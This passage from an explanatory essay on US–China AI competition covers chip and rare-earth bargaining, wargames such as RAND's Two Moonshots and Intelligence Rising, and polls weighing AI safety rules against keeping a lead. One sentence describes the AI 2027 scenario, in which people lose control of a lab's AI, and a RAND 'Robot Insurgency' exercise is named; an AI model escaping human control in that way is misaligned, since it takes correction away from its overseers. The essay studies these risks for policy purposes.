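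The United States and China then bargained over each other's restrictions. In June they agreed in London that China would speed up its licences, and the United States soon lifted its new limits on selling chip-design software to China. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare-earth controls, some of which covered products made outside China. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October, he and Xi agreed to suspend both the American ownership rule and the new Chinese controls for a year.

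China got the United States to shelve a technology restriction within weeks by threatening supplies that American companies needed immediately. The United States has won no concession as clear through its lead in AI. American officials were still raising rare-earth supplies with China in September 2026, almost a year after the suspension, and ABC News quotes the White House as wanting shipments to "return to appropriate levels".

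The American equivalent is the sale of Nvidia chips. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it allowed them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. The lead in chips gave the United States something to bargain with, but it used this to regain a supply of magnets it had before the trade war.

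Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Much the same has happened with the more powerful H200. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the chips that the United States is willing to sell give it little leverage. American officials won't sell the chips China would want most. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

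Selling China better chips might win the United States real concessions on safety, but it would also help Chinese labs catch up. If the United States keeps its whole lead, it gets less in return. Rare-earth threats, like chip controls, push the other side to find replacements, and the United States has been paying to build up its own supply since the shortage.

### What would be stronger evidence

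Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the American lead is the main reason for the talks. They expect a dialogue like this one with a probability of 90% if the lead is the main reason, and 70% if other reasons are enough. The dialogue should then raise their belief in Bessent's explanation only from 50% to about 56%. These numbers are invented, but replacing the 70% with a very low figure would be hard to justify, because trade, fear of misuse and years of Chinese diplomacy were all reasons to expect talks anyway.

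A concession that China would hardly make without American pressure would be much more informative. If its probability were 30% with leverage from the lead and 3% without it, seeing it would raise the same person's belief to about 91%. Several kinds of concession might qualify:

- China lets foreign inspectors check how its largest data centres use their chips.
- It delays a model that has failed a jointly agreed test, although its developer is ready to release it.
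- It stops its labs from publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of hacking ability.

China might make a concession for its own reasons, such as restricting open weights to protect its companies. The case that the US lead gave Washington leverage would be strongest if China had refused a measure while the gap was small, accepted it after the gap grew, and received access to American models or chips in return. The case would be weaker if Washington had also offered to drop tariffs.

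The Soviet Union accepted missile limits when it was near parity with the United States. If China similarly accepted AI inspections after narrowing the gap to a few weeks, having refused them when it was further behind, that would suggest the US lead had hindered an agreement more than it had helped.

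## Exercises and opinion surveys: how players and publics treat a lead

No government has yet had to decide whether to give up a large lead in AI because its own models had become too dangerous. Researchers study how a government might decide by having people act out the choice in exercises, and pollsters ask the public what it would prefer. Players disagree about whether to race, mostly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In polls, most Americans want both a lead and strict safety rules, but choose the rules if they can't have both.

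### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, trying to build AI that would transform the world. It began in 2018 as free-form role play and got firmer rules a year later. Teams choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and facilitators decide what happens next, partly by rolling dice.

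The facilitators later described patterns from 43 games over four years. Racing made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cyberattacks and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete, so a team could seldom reach one just by keeping its lead.

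That is only weak evidence against the idea that a lead is enough for safety, because the designers decided how dangerous racing would be. If the rules make hurried research risky, racing will often end in disaster, even if real AI is different. The players' trouble with agreements is more informative because they negotiated those themselves.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

In RAND's exercises, all the players are on the same side. They form a mock Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They get news of an AI crisis and have about two hours to recommend a response. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. These took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND has now run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

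Two Moonshots is the scenario that deals most directly with a lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

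Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Many players favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposed giving AI labs access to classified data.

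All the players in a run had the same information about the lead, so the lead can't explain why they disagreed. They differed over how dangerous AI is and how much winning is worth, which also shape a country's choice in the formal models of racing.

The scenario also starts with a Chinese crash programme for AGI, which makes a competitive response easier to defend. There is little sign of such a programme in reality. Because everyone played an American, the players could not find out whether China would have accepted an offer.

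RAND's other scenarios deal with different emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with a similar mock committee. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI and earlier warning of biological threats. Both measures would be useful whichever country was ahead.

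### Exercises in 2026

RAND has also used its method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing an AI-enabled crisis. The practical problem for these governments is how to respond to AI that mostly comes from abroad.

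On 21 July, members of two House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing in an exercise set in the summer of 2027. According to *Red Kraken*, by the think tank CSIS, the think tank trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Members of Congress are better stand-ins for a government than most players. But an agent trained on past attacks will probably attack, so the exercise is more useful for testing American cyber defences than for learning whether Xi would accept a deal.

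### What a game can and can't show

Games are good at revealing what planners have overlooked. The players in Two Moonshots realised they needed a way to judge whether the company had AGI and whether China's timetable was realistic. A government can prepare to make these judgements before a crisis. Games with opposing teams can also reveal misread signals, because facilitators can compare what each team intended with what its opponents believed.

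Exercises can't show how likely an outcome is. Suppose all six runs of Two Moonshots had ended with a recommendation to race. Even if real governments showed restraint in 39% of such crises, all six runs would still end that way about 5% of the time. This calculation also treats the runs as a random sample of real crises, which they aren't, because the players have two hours, no voters to answer to, and no real lives at stake.

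Designers can also choose the ending. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by a team that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In one of its two endings, an American lab presses on for fear of China and people lose control of its AI, while in the other the lab slows down and people keep control. The team wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. The exercises may have made both endings more realistic, but they didn't establish which is more likely.

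### The 64% who want superintelligence held back

The best-known poll on slowing down comes from a campaigning group, the Future of Life Institute. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The pollsters defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They told respondents that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks while proponents expect enormous benefits.

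Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That figure combines about 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that the same share, 64%, supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, in answer to a separate question.

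In the same survey, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Respondents rated each reason and policy separately, so they could agree with policies that conflict. For example, 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

The description, especially the part about months or weeks, may have made respondents more worried. But it matters more for the argument about a lead that the 64% were not choosing what the United States should do if China carried on. Someone can want every country to hold superintelligence back without wanting the United States to do so alone.

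### Most Americans want to be ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to do so.

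Other polls seem to find much stronger support. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring survey of 2,000 people in which 72% rated US leadership at least 6 out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10.

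The Pew and Gallup results are closer than they look, because adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to its top two gives 77%, almost the same as Gallup's figure. Roughly three quarters of Americans want the United States to be ahead, and about four in ten feel strongly about it. In the Gallup survey, 42% also wanted the country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while only 14% wanted it to work independently.

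Few of them think the United States is ahead now. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Foreigners tend to agree. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and clear majorities in 11 of them put China in front, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. However, the United States leads in model scores and chip counts.

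A mistaken belief in being behind leads to risk-taking in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but the American public doesn't seem to react like that.

### Rules or speed

When pollsters make people choose between safety and speed in AI development, people choose safety by a wide margin. Gallup framed the choice in terms of rules, while a Fox News poll gave staying ahead of China as the reason for speed (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The polling firm Change Research has asked about competitiveness in general and China in particular. Its results are reported in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

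| Poll | When and whom | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research | March 2025, US voters | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness | 62% to 20% |
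| Balara | December 2025, 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Avoid strict rules that could cost the US its lead | Majority for stricter rules |

The pattern holds among Republicans too. In Gallup's poll, 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. In the Change Research poll of April 2026, more Republicans supported stricter regulation than opposed it, even if that might mean losing the lead. TIME reported similar agreement between the parties in 2024. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll with this result, though the group that commissioned it represents artists and others whose work AI threatens.

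All these questions treat caution and speed as opposites, and none includes Aschenbrenner's option of using a lead to allow for caution. A pollster could ask whether an American company should hold back a dangerous model for six months if that would cut the US lead from eight months to two. Support for caution might be even higher, because the country would still be ahead afterwards, but it might fall if respondents were told that an American competitor would not wait.

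### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation. Most of the messages had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. People who read the warning were also more likely to think that the country had to choose between investing and cooperating.

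The experiment measured support for military spending rather than safety rules, and it took place four years before ChatGPT. It still suggests that a warning about the race can change opinion more than an appeal to win it. By contrast, America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling project, concluded from an older poll that the threat of China taking the lead can weaken support for restrictions, though only a minority in that poll favoured rapid development.

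Comparing the Gallup and Fox polls can't show whether mentioning China changes support. Gallup found 80% support with a question that didn't mention China, and Fox got a similar result with one that did, but Gallup surveyed all adults and recorded 11% as unsure, while Fox surveyed registered voters, almost all of whom chose one of the two options. A proper test would put both versions of the question in one survey. Detecting a fall in support from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 people per version, so a poll the size of Pew's would be more than large enough.

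Other features of a question's wording can matter as much as a mention of China. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, asked Republican voters how the government should treat risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose mandatory government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither" (ARI 2026). Respondents who preferred voluntary testing could only choose "neither". Another question began by stating that Trump could "force" China to agree to American AI rules, which assumes leverage that the United States has yet to demonstrate in the 2026 AI talks.

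### AI researchers and the Chinese public

AI researchers have seemed less concerned than the public about competition between the United States and China. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that when researchers rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage its risks carefully, they averaged 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 among Americans generally. Researchers who had gone to university in China gave higher ratings (2.26) than those who had studied in Europe (1.59). A researcher who thought the problem serious but unmanageable could also have given it a low score. The answers predate the export controls and today's models.

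Researchers worry more about AI itself. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. But the respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so concern about catastrophe doesn't necessarily mean support for a pause.

Good evidence on the Chinese public is scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people who like AI products don't necessarily want their government to race. It is also unclear how freely Chinese respondents would answer if asked whether Beijing should accept a smaller role in AI for the sake of safety.

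### From preferences to policy

American policy has been closer to the competitive players' advice in Two Moonshots than to the majority view in polls. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead. In June Sacks warned that if AI had an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, "we could lose this AI race to China", according to POLITICO's *People around the world see a winner on AI*. Most voters say they would accept that risk in exchange for stricter rules, but a poll answer doesn't commit them to anything, and probably few of them choose a president on this issue.

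The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the US government will do, but better evidence that a president who slowed AI down would probably have public support, at least at first. That support might not last if China then produced an obviously better model. The exercises are somewhat better evidence of how officials would reason under pressure, particularly when real officials take part, and they show which beliefs are most likely to change a decision. Neither the polls nor the exercises provide much evidence about the Chinese government.

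Roussel and colleagues treat growing public concern as a sign that governments will come to fear uncontrolled superintelligence more, which in their model makes a mutual pause more likely. The share of Americans worried about the increased use of AI has risen modestly, from 68% in 2023 to 73% in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). Much of that worry has little to do with superintelligence. In the same poll of 4,531 adults, 53% feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. A government can respond to that fear with retraining or unemployment benefits while continuing to race.
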